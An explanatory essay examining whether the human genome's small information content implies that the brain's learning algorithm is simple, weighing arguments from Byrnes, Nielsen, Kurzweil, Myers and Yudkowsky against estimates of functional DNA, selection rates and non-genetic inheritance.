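# Does the small size of the human genome show that the brain's learning algorithm is simple?

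## The argument from a small genome, premise by premise

The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and only part of it affects the brain. Yet people learn languages, found companies and do physics. Some AI researchers infer that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly compact, and that engineers could therefore find it or something that does the same job. Critics, including some biologists, reply that a genome works nothing like a blueprint and that its length is a poor guide to the complexity of what grows from it.

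A genome is an organism's complete set of DNA, the double-stranded molecule that parents pass to their offspring. Base pairs join the two strands, and each pair takes one of four forms. Recording a base pair therefore takes two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which comes to about 750 megabytes. The brain contains on the order of 100 billion neurons, the cells that pass signals to one another, and around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where the signals cross. One writer in *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimated that a full list of the connections would take roughly 10^14 bytes, compared with 10^9 for the genome. Neuroscientists call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck, and the disagreement is over what follows from it.

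In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, lack it. His evidence is the human brain. He points first to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he takes to be more or less one uniform learning procedure that starts from random settings. For readers who reject that picture, he argues that the whole brain's algorithm still has to be "simple enough to fit in our (rather small) genome". He adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design. The claim matters to Byrnes because he expects a small group to turn the missing idea into superhuman AI with little computing power and little warning.

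### The genome as code, a lifetime as training

The inference depends on a distinction between a learning algorithm and what it learns. A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a brain or machine changes itself in response to experience. In an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes explains the difference with a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. One algorithm in the program chooses moves based on what is on the screen. The other is the learning algorithm, which keeps editing the first so that it tends to play better. Programmers write the learning algorithm by hand, and it produces the finished player through training.

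Byrnes then compares the genome to the code repository, the folder of source code needed to train and run the player. He compares a human lifetime of learning to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained player. Besides the learning algorithm, the repository specifies the layout of the network, the size of each adjustment and the reward that counts as success. The biological equivalents of these additional specifications count as innate priors, meaning anything inherited that makes some things easier to learn or do than others.

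In this comparison, the length of the genome limits the size of the repository but not the complexity of the trained player. An adult who speaks Portuguese and can fix a gearbox has information that came in through the eyes and ears, and the number of base pairs doesn't limit how much of it there can be. The argument is therefore compatible with any degree of complexity in the adult brain, because it concerns only what a person starts with.

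Byrnes notes that the comparison has no place for evolution, because the engineers who wrote the code have taken over its role. But engineers write code that other engineers can read, and natural selection was under no pressure to make the genome readable, so anyone who pictures the genome as a code repository is likely to assume that it is readable, which nobody has shown. The distinction between algorithm and content is also less clear in people because, as Byrnes grants, a student can learn study strategies that change how she learns afterwards. In what follows, the brain's learning algorithm means the inherited part of the procedure.

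### Length, running cost and search cost

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it in a chosen programming language. For example, the first billion digits of pi take more than three billion bits to store digit by digit, but a program of about a dozen lines can print them. Any program that produces the object gives an upper bound on K, since the shortest program cannot be longer. No general method exists for proving that a given program is the shortest, so a much shorter program may exist even when the only known one is long.

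The shortest program for a task often takes more time, energy or computation to run than a longer one. The simplest programs for computing pi, for example, do work that grows with the square of the number of digits, so an ordinary computer would need many years to compute a billion digits. Programs that use cleverer formulas need more code but finish within an hour.

Search effort is the work needed to find a program that works. Suppose someone receives a long stretch of pi from far beyond the decimal point, with no label. The digits look random by the ordinary tests and give no obvious clue to the dozen-line program that generates them. Trying programs blindly is hopeless, because there are 2^n strings of n bits and every added bit doubles the work. A commenter under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a LessWrong post, illustrated this with Minecraft, a video game that builds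 each landscape from a number called a seed. If a player wants a useful arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify, she will have to try roughly 2^100 seeds, or about 10^30, before one happens to produce it, even though the specification would fit in thirteen bytes.

### The five premises

With those terms in place, the argument comes apart into steps.

1. The human genome holds few bits.
2. Nearly all inherited design passes through the genome.
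3. So the innate part of the brain has a short description.
4. The learning algorithm is a fraction of that innate part.
5. People can rediscover, with modest effort, whatever has a short description.

The number of bits in the genome can be measured, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how many of them are relevant to the brain.

The claim that inherited design passes through the genome carries more weight than it seems to. Description length is relative to a language, and DNA means nothing without a living cell to read it. Written out, the ceiling is

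K(innate brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(whatever reads the genome),

up to a small constant for joining the two together. If the second term is small, or if the cell's own machinery traces back to the same DNA, the genome's size settles the matter. If cells or wombs contribute a large body of design from some other source, it does not. Given a small second term, the short description of the innate brain follows by arithmetic, provided that "innate brain" means the recipe. Any particular newborn's brain also contains accidents of growth, and a description that reproduced every one of them could be enormous.

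The learning algorithm is only part of the inherited recipe, but a part can have a longer description than the whole that contains it. A two-line program can print every whole number with a thousand binary digits, yet most of those numbers each need close to a thousand bits, because the description has to pick one out from all the rest. The step still works for the brain because picking out the learning algorithm should take little information. Given the whole recipe, a short phrase like "the rules by which connections in the cortex change" is enough to identify it. Much of the recipe can also be left out. Byrnes's example is whatever in the brain determines which muscles contract when a person vomits, which no builder of an intelligent machine would need to copy.

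The last premise is about how much work it takes to find something, while the earlier ones are about length. It is false as a general principle, because the Minecraft seed is short but practically impossible to find. Defending the premise requires a further claim about the search for the brain's learning algorithm, for instance that the algorithm rests on principles a good engineer would reach by reasoning, or that neuroscientists can narrow the possibilities by studying brains.

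### Compact, understandable, cheap to find

People conclude from the argument, often all at once, that the learning algorithm is compact, that humans could understand it, and that finding it would take few resources. Only compactness follows from the first four premises, and it is a weaker result than "simple core" suggests, because tens of millions of bytes, though short compared with a list of the brain's connections, is very long compared with a physical law.

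Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer on computing, suggested that a description compact enough to fit in the genome might be understandable in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* (2015), the appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He supposed for the sake of argument that about 125 million bits cover the genetic differences between human and chimpanzee brains. That is equivalent to about 25 million words of English text, or thirty King James Bibles. Nielsen wrote that perhaps no single person could understand it all, but a group of specialists might do so collectively. He guessed that the interesting principles of human thought lie in those genetic differences, but admitted that they might lie instead in what people share with chimpanzees, in which case there would be more to understand.

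The conversion into Bibles measures only length. People write English prose for others to understand, and specialists who could read thirty Bibles' worth of it in a few years might still fail to understand the same quantity of interacting chemical instructions. Nielsen was also cautious about simplicity. He liked the idea of a simple algorithm mainly as a spur to research, and did not believe that anyone would ever find a program of under a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence.

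A small genome is also compatible with a brain that has no core algorithm. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that intelligence comes from a large society of small, dissimilar processes. Nielsen quotes him as saying that "the trick is that there is no trick". If the genome's budget for the brain is 25 million bytes, one of the lower estimates, then 500 unrelated mechanisms could each have 50,000 bytes, the length of a long essay. Nielsen replies that brain regions that look different may grow out of common principles, as the motions of comets and planets follow from one law of gravity. That is possible, but the evidence for common principles has to come from studying brains, because the byte count is compatible with either arrangement.

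Byrnes acknowledges that the core has been hard to find. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he observes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out what the cortex does, and that they still disagree about its layers. He attributes this to the fact that simple ideas can take a long time to arrive. Statisticians, he says, were confused about cause and effect for decades, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a framework that looks elegant in hindsight. The first commenter under the essay used the same observation to argue against him, noting that a thirty-page guide could convey much of what makes modern language models work, yet getting there still took many years of research. The two agree that a short answer can take a long time to reach, but disagree about how much work remains once an approach of the new kind begins to show promise. The size of the genome offers little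 help with that question.

### Who has used the argument, and for what

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, made the calculation famous around 2010. He estimated that the genome, after allowing for its repetitions, holds about 50 million bytes, and used that figure as a guide to how long a program for the brain would have to be. The biologist PZ Myers replied scornfully in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. One of his examples was RHEB, a small protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain and would amount to about 12 bytes of code on Kurzweil's accounting. What a protein does depends on how it folds and how it interacts with tens of thousands of other proteins in the cell, and Myers said that nobody could calculate all of that, even in principle.

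His objection is decisive against anyone who proposes to grow a brain from DNA in simulation. The simulation would take a prohibitive amount of computation, and the programmer would also have to supply the chemistry that is already present in a real cell. The objection is weaker against the claim that some program of moderate length can do what the brain does, because such a program need not simulate protein folding. Kurzweil's critics and defenders were partly arguing about different programs.

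Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued for the same conclusion from the limits of the process that designed the brain. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, pointed out that natural selection produced human beings through mutation, recombination and differential survival, with no foresight or abstract thought, so a process does not need to be very clever to produce a design for human-level intelligence. On his naive estimate, natural selection went through 10^30 to 10^40 organisms first, and the true figure could be far higher. A blind search of that size could specify only about 100 to 133 bits. Natural selection specified far more because it keeps partial successes and builds on them. Whether engineers could also find the brain's learning algorithm by building on partial successes is a large part of what premise 5 leaves open. Yudkowsky had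 also argued, in work that *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* summarises, that mutation would degrade anything beyond about 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA in a mammal, so the genome could hold far less meaningful information than its raw length would allow.

In a 2019 paper, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different conclusion from the same mismatch. He argued that animals owe much of their competence to inherited wiring, which the genome encodes as compact rules for growing it. He emphasizes innate structure where Byrnes emphasizes learning, and the genome's size can't show which emphasis is right. It limits the total amount a brain can inherit, but doesn't determine how much of that specifies innate wiring and how much specifies the learning algorithm.

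Byrnes puts less weight on genome size than on the fact that people master rocket engineering, for which nothing in their ancestors' lives could have prepared them specifically. He puts still more weight on the uniformity of the cortex. He doesn't expect anyone to build a thinking machine by studying DNA, and uses the genome's length only to set an upper limit on how complicated the learning algorithm can be.

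## How much information the genome holds, and how much of it concerns the brain

### From base pairs to bytes

A more exact count of the human genome is 3.1 billion base pairs. At two bits each, one copy holds 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Most cells carry two copies, one from each parent, but these differ at only about one position in a thousand, so the second adds little information.

Some people give a figure four times as large. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 interview with the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the genome at 3 gigabytes without explaining the number. It probably comes from the way databases usually store DNA, as text with one letter (A, C, G or T) for each base pair. A computer normally uses a full byte, or eight bits, for each letter, although two bits are enough to distinguish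 four letters.

Comparisons with books have the same weakness. The geneticists Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, equate 49 megabytes of DNA with about 80 average-length English books, which assumes one byte per letter. Nielsen, in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, assumed one bit per letter because English is predictable. At that rate, 49 megabytes would fill about 640 books.

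The genome holds at most two bits per base pair, and less if its sequence has predictable patterns. It contains many repeats, but they are inexact. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a stretch of DNA that occurs over and over, sometimes backwards, sometimes cut in half, sometimes with a tenth of its letters changed. General-purpose compression programs, such as those that make zip files, look for exact repetition, so they do little better on human DNA than plain two-bit packing. Specialised programs do somewhat better but still leave several hundred megabytes.

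### How much of the sequence does anything

Excluding the DNA that makes no difference to the organism shrinks the total much further, though the amount depends on what counts as making a difference.

The highest well-known estimate of how much of the genome is functional comes from ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, a consortium that catalogued biochemical activity across the genome. About 80% of the genome, or 620 megabytes, is functional if a stretch counts whenever at least one of ENCODE's tests detects activity there. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) object that the result then depends on which experiments the consortium chose to run and where it set its statistical cut-offs. They also doubt that introns, the stretches inside genes that a cell copies into RNA and then cuts out, should count merely because the cell copies them.

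Rands and colleagues asked instead how much of the genome is under purifying selection, meaning that natural selection tends to remove changes to it. They looked at insertions and deletions, which are mutations that add or remove letters. Where these mutations do no harm, they occur more or less at random, and the distances between neighbouring ones follow a predictable distribution. When the team aligned the genomes of pairs of mammals, they found many more long stretches without insertions or deletions than chance would produce. The size of the excess indicates the amount of DNA that natural selection has protected in both species.

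The amount was smaller for more distantly related species. By this measure, humans and horses share about 111 million protected base pairs, while humans and mice share only about 69 million. Rands and colleagues attribute this to stretches of DNA outside the protein-coding genes gaining and losing functions over time, with half of the protected sequence turning over in roughly 130 million years. They extrapolated to present-day humans and estimated that selection protects 8.2% of the genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million base pairs. At two bits per base pair, 8.2% of the genome comes to about 64 megabytes.

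A different method gives a similar answer. *Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome to be under Selective Constraint* (2010) compared the human genome with those of 33 other mammals to find regions where DNA letters had changed unusually slowly. These regions covered about 7% of the genome. But comparisons across distant species miss DNA that became useful recently, and there is good evidence that such DNA exists. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* (2023) describes stretches of regulatory DNA, which helps control when genes are active. Selection has preserved these stretches specifically in primates and still seems to protect them in living people. The extrapolation by Rands and colleagues is meant to include such recent DNA, but it assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time, which they admit they cannot formally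 justify. Other estimates they review range from 3% to 15%.

### Why protected letters are not the same as information

The 64-megabyte estimate comes from counting two bits for every letter in the protected 8.2% of the genome. Peck and Waxman call this way of counting naive, and it can give a figure that is too high or too low.

Some protected letters carry less than two bits. Three DNA letters can hold six bits, but they specify one of only 21 options, twenty amino acids or a stop signal, which takes about 4.4 bits. Different DNA sequences can therefore encode the same protein. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that the sites where regulatory proteins attach to DNA can also often vary in both sequence and position without harm.

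However, DNA that looks unprotected may still contain information. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population with 1,000 sites in the genome, each of which came in two forms, one slightly better than the other. Selection on each site was so weak that it contributed only 0.088 bits, compared with one bit for a site that selection fully controlled. Together the sites contributed 88 bits, enough to move the trait they influenced far from its value under chance alone. A search for strongly protected letters would find almost nothing in such a genome. This matters for the brain because inherited differences between people in psychological traits mostly come from many variants with tiny effects.

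Peck and Waxman describe a case in which counting letters fails more drastically. They use a standard model in which the effect of each letter on fitness depends on every other letter. A population starts with a random genome of 5 million letters and evolves until no single change can improve it, which takes about 17 beneficial mutations on average. Every possible change is then harmful, so a biologist counting protected letters would conclude that natural selection had put 10 million bits of information into the genome. Yet all but about 17 of the letters are left over from the random start. Real genomes fall somewhere between this extreme and one where each letter acts independently.

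Whether this undermines the argument from genome size depends on what the count is used for. Writing down that particular genome would still take about 10 million bits, wherever the letters came from, so counting them is still a sensible way to put an upper limit on the length of the inherited recipe. But an engineer could use any design that works as well, and most of the 10 million bits may be accidents that a different working design would replace with other accidents.

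The accidents still make the result hard to understand. Aaronson imagined a programmer whose code mostly appears at random, and who may correct only a limited number of bits, K. In one sense, the finished program has at most K bits of meaningful information. But a reader would find far more than K bits serving a function, because the random parts and the chosen parts have come to depend on one another. The parts of a brain could depend on one another in the same way, even if selection contributed little information to its design.

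### What share concerns the brain

When Patel asked how many letters of DNA specify the brain's innate circuits, Marblestone said he didn't know. He pointed out that people share many genes with yeast, and that much of the genome is needed just to have a cell that can get energy, recycle waste and copy itself. Someone building an intelligent machine wouldn't need those instructions.

Leaving out the instructions for basic cell upkeep probably reduces the total only slightly. The genome of baker's yeast is enough for a complete cell and has about 12 million base pairs, or 3 megabytes. Peck and Waxman note that the smallest known genomes of DNA-based organisms have about 150,000 base pairs, which is under 40 kilobytes. If basic upkeep takes a few megabytes in people too, most of the 64 megabytes remains. It is harder to separate the instructions for the brain from those for the rest of the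 body.

The percentage of the genome that concerns the brain can't be stated exactly, because the same DNA often serves both the brain and the rest of the body. For example, some of the proteins that guide growing nerve fibres also guide growing blood vessels. Other genes matter greatly to the brain but contain none of its design. In the inherited disease phenylketonuria, a faulty liver enzyme lets the amino acid phenylalanine build up in the blood, which causes severe intellectual disability if untreated. The argument from genome size is about the DNA that describes how a brain works, so it should exclude the gene for that enzyme. The DNA that remains would be much less than all the DNA that affects the brain.

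Biologists also don't know what all the protected DNA does. Rands and colleagues estimated that about 70 million protected base pairs, more than a quarter of their total, lie outside any gene or regulatory element in the catalogues they used. Some of these stretches may work in tissues or at stages of growth that ENCODE never examined, and the share involved in the brain could be large or small.

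Marblestone suggested a more modest measurement, counting the genes that distinguish one type of brain cell from another and adding up the DNA they occupy. Researchers have begun to map the cell types in each brain region by recording which genes are active in them, and those maps would make the count possible. The total would leave out much of the DNA for machinery that all cells share, so it would be closer to the figure the argument depends on. It would not be a percentage of the genome "for" the brain, since Marblestone expects areas such as the visual and auditory cortex to reuse many of the same genes.

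### A budget for the brain

We can still estimate rough limits if we state our guesses. The table starts from the full 775 megabytes, with every guess low in one column and high in the other.

| Step | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence at two bits per base pair | 775 MB | 775 MB |
| Share that selection protects | 7.1%, the bottom of the range from Rands and colleagues: 55 MB | 15%, the upper limit that Hledík and colleagues give for detectable selection in humans: 116 MB |
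| Information per protected base pair | 1 bit, a guess: 28 MB | 2 bits, the maximum: 116 MB |
| Share that concerns the brain | 10%, a guess: about 3 MB | 100%, which is certainly too much: 116 MB |

Both columns leave out any information spread thinly over weakly selected DNA, and nobody has measured how much that is. Anyone who doubts the biological assumptions behind these estimates can use the genome's full size, 775 megabytes, which doesn't depend on them.

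The high budget is about forty times the low one. Most of that gap comes from the brain's share, which differs by a factor of ten between the two columns. The other two choices contribute about a factor of two each, so better estimates of how much DNA is functional would narrow the gap only a little. The low budget equals about five King James Bibles and the high budget more than two hundred, using Nielsen's conversion into English text.

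Kurzweil's estimate of 50 million bytes for the whole genome is close to the 55 to 72 megabytes that Rands and colleagues' range implies at two bits per letter. That total is plausible because most human DNA has no detectable effect on fitness. Kurzweil's own reasoning was weaker. He reached the figure by allowing for repetition, but no ordinary lossless compression program can shrink the genome's 775 megabytes more than fifteenfold. Recognisable repeats make up about half of the genome, so even deleting all of them would leave more than 300 megabytes.

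Yudkowsky's limit of 25 megabytes has held up less well. He reasoned that, on average, every harmful mutation must eventually cause one death or one failure to reproduce. Copying errors affect about one base in 100 million per generation, and he assumed that mammals can survive losing about half of each generation to selection. Selection could then maintain about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits each. In the comments, he concluded that the brain's "core learning algorithms" must fit within this limit.

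Yudkowsky tested the calculation by simulating a sexually reproducing population, and the results did not match it. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population can maintain grows with the inverse square of the mutation rate, which would leave room for the entire genome. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite his figure. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* fairly points out that a failed upper limit does not prove that the genome contains more. But Yudkowsky had defined meaningful bases as those where a change reduces fitness, and Rands and colleagues' estimate of at least 220 million such bases is more than twice his limit.

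### What separates people from chimpanzees

Counting only the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes gives a smaller number. Nielsen took the two to differ at about 125 million of their 3 billion base pairs, which is 250 million bits at two bits per base pair. He guessed that half of those bits concern the brain, which gave him the 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes, that he converted into Bibles.

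His two bits record what each differing letter is but not where it is. If all 125 million differences were scattered singly through the genome, their positions would take about another six bits apiece, and the full list would take roughly 950 million bits, nearly four times his total. The actual number of bits is lower because many of the differences come in long inserted or deleted stretches, and each stretch needs only one position. His count also predates the complete ape genomes that geneticists published in 2025. These include repetitive regions that earlier versions left out, so the raw number of differences is likely to rise.

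A much larger correction lowers the estimate. Most differences between the two species probably do nothing, since most of the genome does nothing. If only 8.2% of them matter, Nielsen's 250 million bits fall to about 20 million, or 2.6 megabytes, for the whole body. That share is also a guess. It could be lower, because selection removes changes from protected DNA and so makes differences rarer there than elsewhere. It could also be higher, because selection favours the occasional useful change, and some useful changes may lie outside the regions that surveys detect.

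However small the number gets, it describes a modification and takes the chimpanzee brain as given. In the notation of description length, and up to a small constant,

K(human brain) ≤ K(chimpanzee brain) + K(changes from chimpanzee to human),

and the comparison limits only the last term. A software update can be tiny even when the program it updates is enormous. To someone who already had a machine with the abilities of a chimpanzee, the size of the update would be very useful to know, but nobody starting from nothing can use it as a measure of the whole job.

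Nielsen guessed that the interesting principles lie in the part that is new in humans, but Marblestone leans the other way. He thinks the mouse cortex has a lot in common with the human one, and he compares much of the human change to building a neural network with eight layers instead of six, which takes hardly any extra code. If he is right, Nielsen's calculation leaves out most of the learning algorithm, and we can learn little about how complicated the algorithm is from the small difference between the species.

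### How fast selection can add information

The rate at which natural selection can add information to the genome sets a separate limit. The geneticist Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured genetic information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. He calculated that the information gained is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better gene variant replaces a worse one. His value for that loss, 0.199, gives a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals have accumulated a total on the order of 10^8 bits, or about 12 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

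In 1995 Robert Worden derived a limit on how fast the information behind any one part of an organism can grow, typically a small fraction of a bit per generation. A simple argument suggests why such limits are so low. If half of each generation dies without offspring, selection provides only one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, for the whole population.

Hledík and colleagues showed that selection can go much faster. Their limit on the information gained in one generation is

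ΔD ≤ k × N × C.

D measures, in bits, how far selection has moved the population from where mutation and chance alone would have taken it. N is the number of individuals, and k is the number of parents per birth that are subject to selection, which is at most two in a sexual species. C, the cost of selection, measures how unequally individuals reproduce. It is zero when everyone can expect the same number of offspring, and one bit when half the population has all the offspring.

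The old limit is roughly C alone. The factor N appears because every birth is a separate draw of parents, and a slight bias in each of many thousands of draws adds up. Kimura and Worden had used models that leave out chance, which removes the advantage of a large population. Selection gets near the new limit only if it is weak at each site. Strong selection mostly affects how fast a variant spreads, which no longer matters once the variant has taken over the population.

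For a population of 10,000 with two parents per individual and a modest selection cost of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations that makes 6 × 10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes, about a tenth of what the genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues doubt that the genome gained this much, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have undone part of the gain.

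The physicist David MacKay had already found a faster rate in 1999, as *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* recounts. He showed that recombination, the shuffling of genes from two parents, lets a population gain more information through selection each generation than it could by reproducing without sex. In his model, the gain per generation can approach the square root of the genome's length in bits, or about 79,000 bits for humans. The model assumes that each gene contributes to fitness independently, but real genes interact a great deal.

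These limits differ enormously in how much change they allow since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Nielsen's figure of 5 million years, with 25 years per generation, gives about 200,000 generations. Over that time, Kimura's rate allows about 7 kilobytes of new information, and one bit per generation allows 25 kilobytes. The limit from Hledík and colleagues, under the same assumptions as before, allows 15 megabytes, and MacKay's rate allows more than the genome can hold. If either of the two lowest figures is right, everything selection added to make people different from chimpanzees would fit in a short document. The 15-megabyte limit is almost exactly what Nielsen guessed for the brain by counting letters, so it gives no reason to lower his estimate.

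## Whether anything besides the genome specifies the brain

### The dispute of 2010

In August 2010 Kurzweil gave a talk about reverse-engineering the brain, or working out how it operates well enough to reproduce its functions in software. According to a press report, he predicted that engineers would do this within a decade. He reportedly also said that the brain's design is in the genome, and that the half of his 50 million bytes that specifies the brain amounts to a million lines of code. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski reportedly agreed that a million lines might be enough.

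In the post that Gizmodo reprinted, Myers disputed the premise. The genome, he wrote, is a collection of molecular tools together with switches that make cells respond to their surroundings. The brain takes shape as billions of cells act on one another, and what each cell does depends on its neighbours and its history. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote, and in his view the program is the organism's development.

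Kurzweil answered that the report had misrepresented him. He said he had predicted two decades and had never proposed building a brain by reading DNA. He had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He said the genome's size limits the information in the brain before the brain interacts with its environment. He also pointed out that the cerebellum, a region that helps with skilled movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and he thought the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

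Myers replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010) that the information in a seed doesn't limit how much information the process that grows from it can contain, because later interactions keep adding more. He compared the genome to a computer processor. Nobody can work out the size of Microsoft Word by counting the transistors on an Intel chip, and a perfect copy of the chip doesn't come with the game Halo: Reach. Myers agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell there, is unique. The genome doesn't specify those differences, and he thought a brain wouldn't work without them.

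Interactions between cells that follow fixed chemical rules add almost nothing to the length of the brain's description, just as a short program can generate any number of digits of pi. Chance does add bits, but an engineer can replace them with bits from any random source. For example, if neurons need varied shapes, the recipe can include an instruction to vary them. Only the environment could give a growing brain useful information that its recipe lacks.

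The processor comparison fits Kurzweil's narrower claim. The number of transistors limits how complicated the chip is, just as the genome limits the complexity of the learning algorithm but not of what a person learns with it. Myers added that nobody can buy a disc with the human operating system on it. The lack of a disc is a serious problem for an engineer if the operating system is additional inherited design, but a much smaller one if learning produces it.

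*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a blog post published two days later, objected more precisely that no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, binocular vision needs input from both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. If that is right, Kurzweil's limit applies to a brain without environmental input, and no such brain exists.

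His claim survives if it is about a rule of growth instead of an object. Write the brain that develops as

B = f(G, R, E),

where G is the genome, R is whatever reads it (the cell, the womb and the laws of physics), and E is everything the growing brain encounters. No brain exists without some E. But once G and R are in place, so is the rule that determines which brains each possible environment would tend to produce. A child who grows up in Lima would have had a different brain in Oslo, but it would have grown by the same rule. The argument from genome size needs a limit on the length of that rule, so what matters is how much of the rule comes from R.

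### Machinery in the cell and the womb

A commenter under Byrnes's 2025 essay guessed that many pieces of the brain's algorithm lie outside the genes, and that machinery in the cell and the womb builds them as the brain grows. Byrnes replied that this doesn't weaken the argument, because the genome specifies that machinery too. He thought the epigenome, the set of chemical marks that affect which genes are active, holds much less design information than the genome, but he invited correction.

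His reply is mostly right, but it is circular, because no genome has ever built a cell without another cell to start from. Compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions a machine can run, are often circular in the same way, because programmers write them in the language they compile. A compiler's source code may then use an abbreviation without stating anywhere what the abbreviation stands for. The meaning survives because programmers use each working copy of the compiler to produce the next. A cell could likewise hold a convention that the DNA depends on but doesn't specify.

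The genetic code, which matches three-letter DNA words to amino acids, is one thing the DNA does not fully specify. Genes specify the molecules that apply the code, but only a cell that already applies it can make those molecules from the genes. With 64 words and 21 possible meanings, the whole code takes at most 64 × log₂ 21 bits, which is about 281 bits or 35 bytes, the equivalent of half a line of text.

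To contribute much more than that, a source outside the DNA would need a great many possible states that lead to different brains. Parents would also have to pass those states on accurately enough for natural selection to build on them.

### How much each source could carry

The egg's mitochondria, the structures that supply it with energy, have their own DNA of about 16,600 base pairs, or 4 kilobytes. Most of the egg's other contents are proteins, fats and RNA that the mother's body made using her DNA, but some cell structures can pass on their form independently of DNA. In the 1960s, biologists reversed some rows of beating hairs on the surface of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, and its descendants inherited the reversed rows for hundreds of generations without any change in their DNA. Certain yeast proteins can take either of two shapes and convert new copies to the same shape.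 If a thousand kinds of protein in the human egg did the same, which nobody has observed, they would carry a thousand bits, or 125 bytes.

Epigenetic marks could hold far more information. The human genome has about 28 million sites where a cell commonly attaches a methyl group, a small chemical tag that often keeps nearby genes switched off. At one bit per site, that is 3.5 megabytes, slightly more than the low budget for the whole brain. But mammals erase most of these tags twice in each generation, once in the cells that become eggs and sperm and again soon after fertilisation. The best-known exceptions are the hundred or so imprinted genes in humans, which keep a tag showing which parent they came from. Each parent's body resets those tags according to its own sex, so they don't accumulate a separate record over generations. Some researchers think that famine or stress leaves marks that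 reach human grandchildren, but others doubt the evidence. Even if such marks are inherited, they fade after a few generations, so natural selection could hardly accumulate a design in them.

Suppose, generously, that 100 substances pass from mother to fetus, that ten different levels of each would lead to different brains, and that every level can change weekly for 40 weeks. The womb could then supply 100 × 40 × log₂ 10 bits of information, or less than 2 kilobytes. The mother's genes and the placenta's largely control those levels anyway. Horses have carried zebra embryos and given birth to zebras, so the differences between zebras and horses don't seem to come from the womb.

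All animals share the laws of physics, so those laws can't explain why a human brain differs from an octopus's, but they could still supply something that every brain needs. The standard theory of particle physics has about 26 constants that physicists have to measure, and at twelve digits each they take about 1,000 bits. The constants also have endless further digits that nobody has measured. These might affect which accidents happen as a brain grows, but they are very unlikely to affect what kind of brain results. Brains grow reliably even though the molecules in a warm cell constantly jostle one another, and changing the hundredth digit of a constant would disturb a cell far less than this jostling does.

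The senses carry far more information than the genome. By one estimate, a single human retina sends the brain about ten million bits per second, which would exceed the genome's 6.2 billion bits in about ten minutes. Children don't inherit this information, and most of it is about particular rooms and faces. The features of the world that every growing brain can rely on are much simpler. For example, objects persist, and two eyes see nearly the same scene.

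Culture is the only source considered here that is both large and inherited. People copy languages, number systems and techniques with some accuracy, and useful versions spread. At Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter, about 10,000 books would match the genome's full 775 megabytes, and many university libraries hold more books than that. The premise that nearly all inherited design passes through the genome is therefore false for people as a whole, and can be true only of what a newborn has before any culture reaches it.

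This weakens one of Byrnes's favourite pieces of evidence, that people can build rockets. Rocket engineers rely on mathematics that other people worked out over centuries, so their success reflects accumulated culture as well as the learning algorithm. Another participant in the discussion of his essay argued that even the correct algorithm would need a good environment and other people to imitate before it did anything interesting. Byrnes's essay offers a partial answer with the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Deaf children who met in new schools in the 1970s and 1980s created a language with its own grammar, although nobody had taught them one. Children can therefore rebuild an important part of culture for themselves, but this took a community and several intakes of pupils, and there is no known case of isolated children rebuilding physics.

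### What cloning can test

In cloning by nuclear transfer, a biologist removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of the egg's DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from another animal. For Dolly, a sheep born in 1996, the nucleus came from an udder cell of a white-faced ewe and the egg came from a black-faced breed. A black-faced ewe carried her, but Dolly had a white face like the ewe that supplied the nucleus. The transplanted nucleus also carried the chemical marks of an udder cell, and the egg reset enough of them for a whole sheep to grow. This resetting often fails, and Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

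Dolly's white face shows that a difference between breeds came from the nucleus. The experiment can't measure what the eggs of both breeds have in common. If every sheep's egg contained a megabyte of information specifying the sheep brain, Dolly would have received it from the egg donor without anyone noticing.

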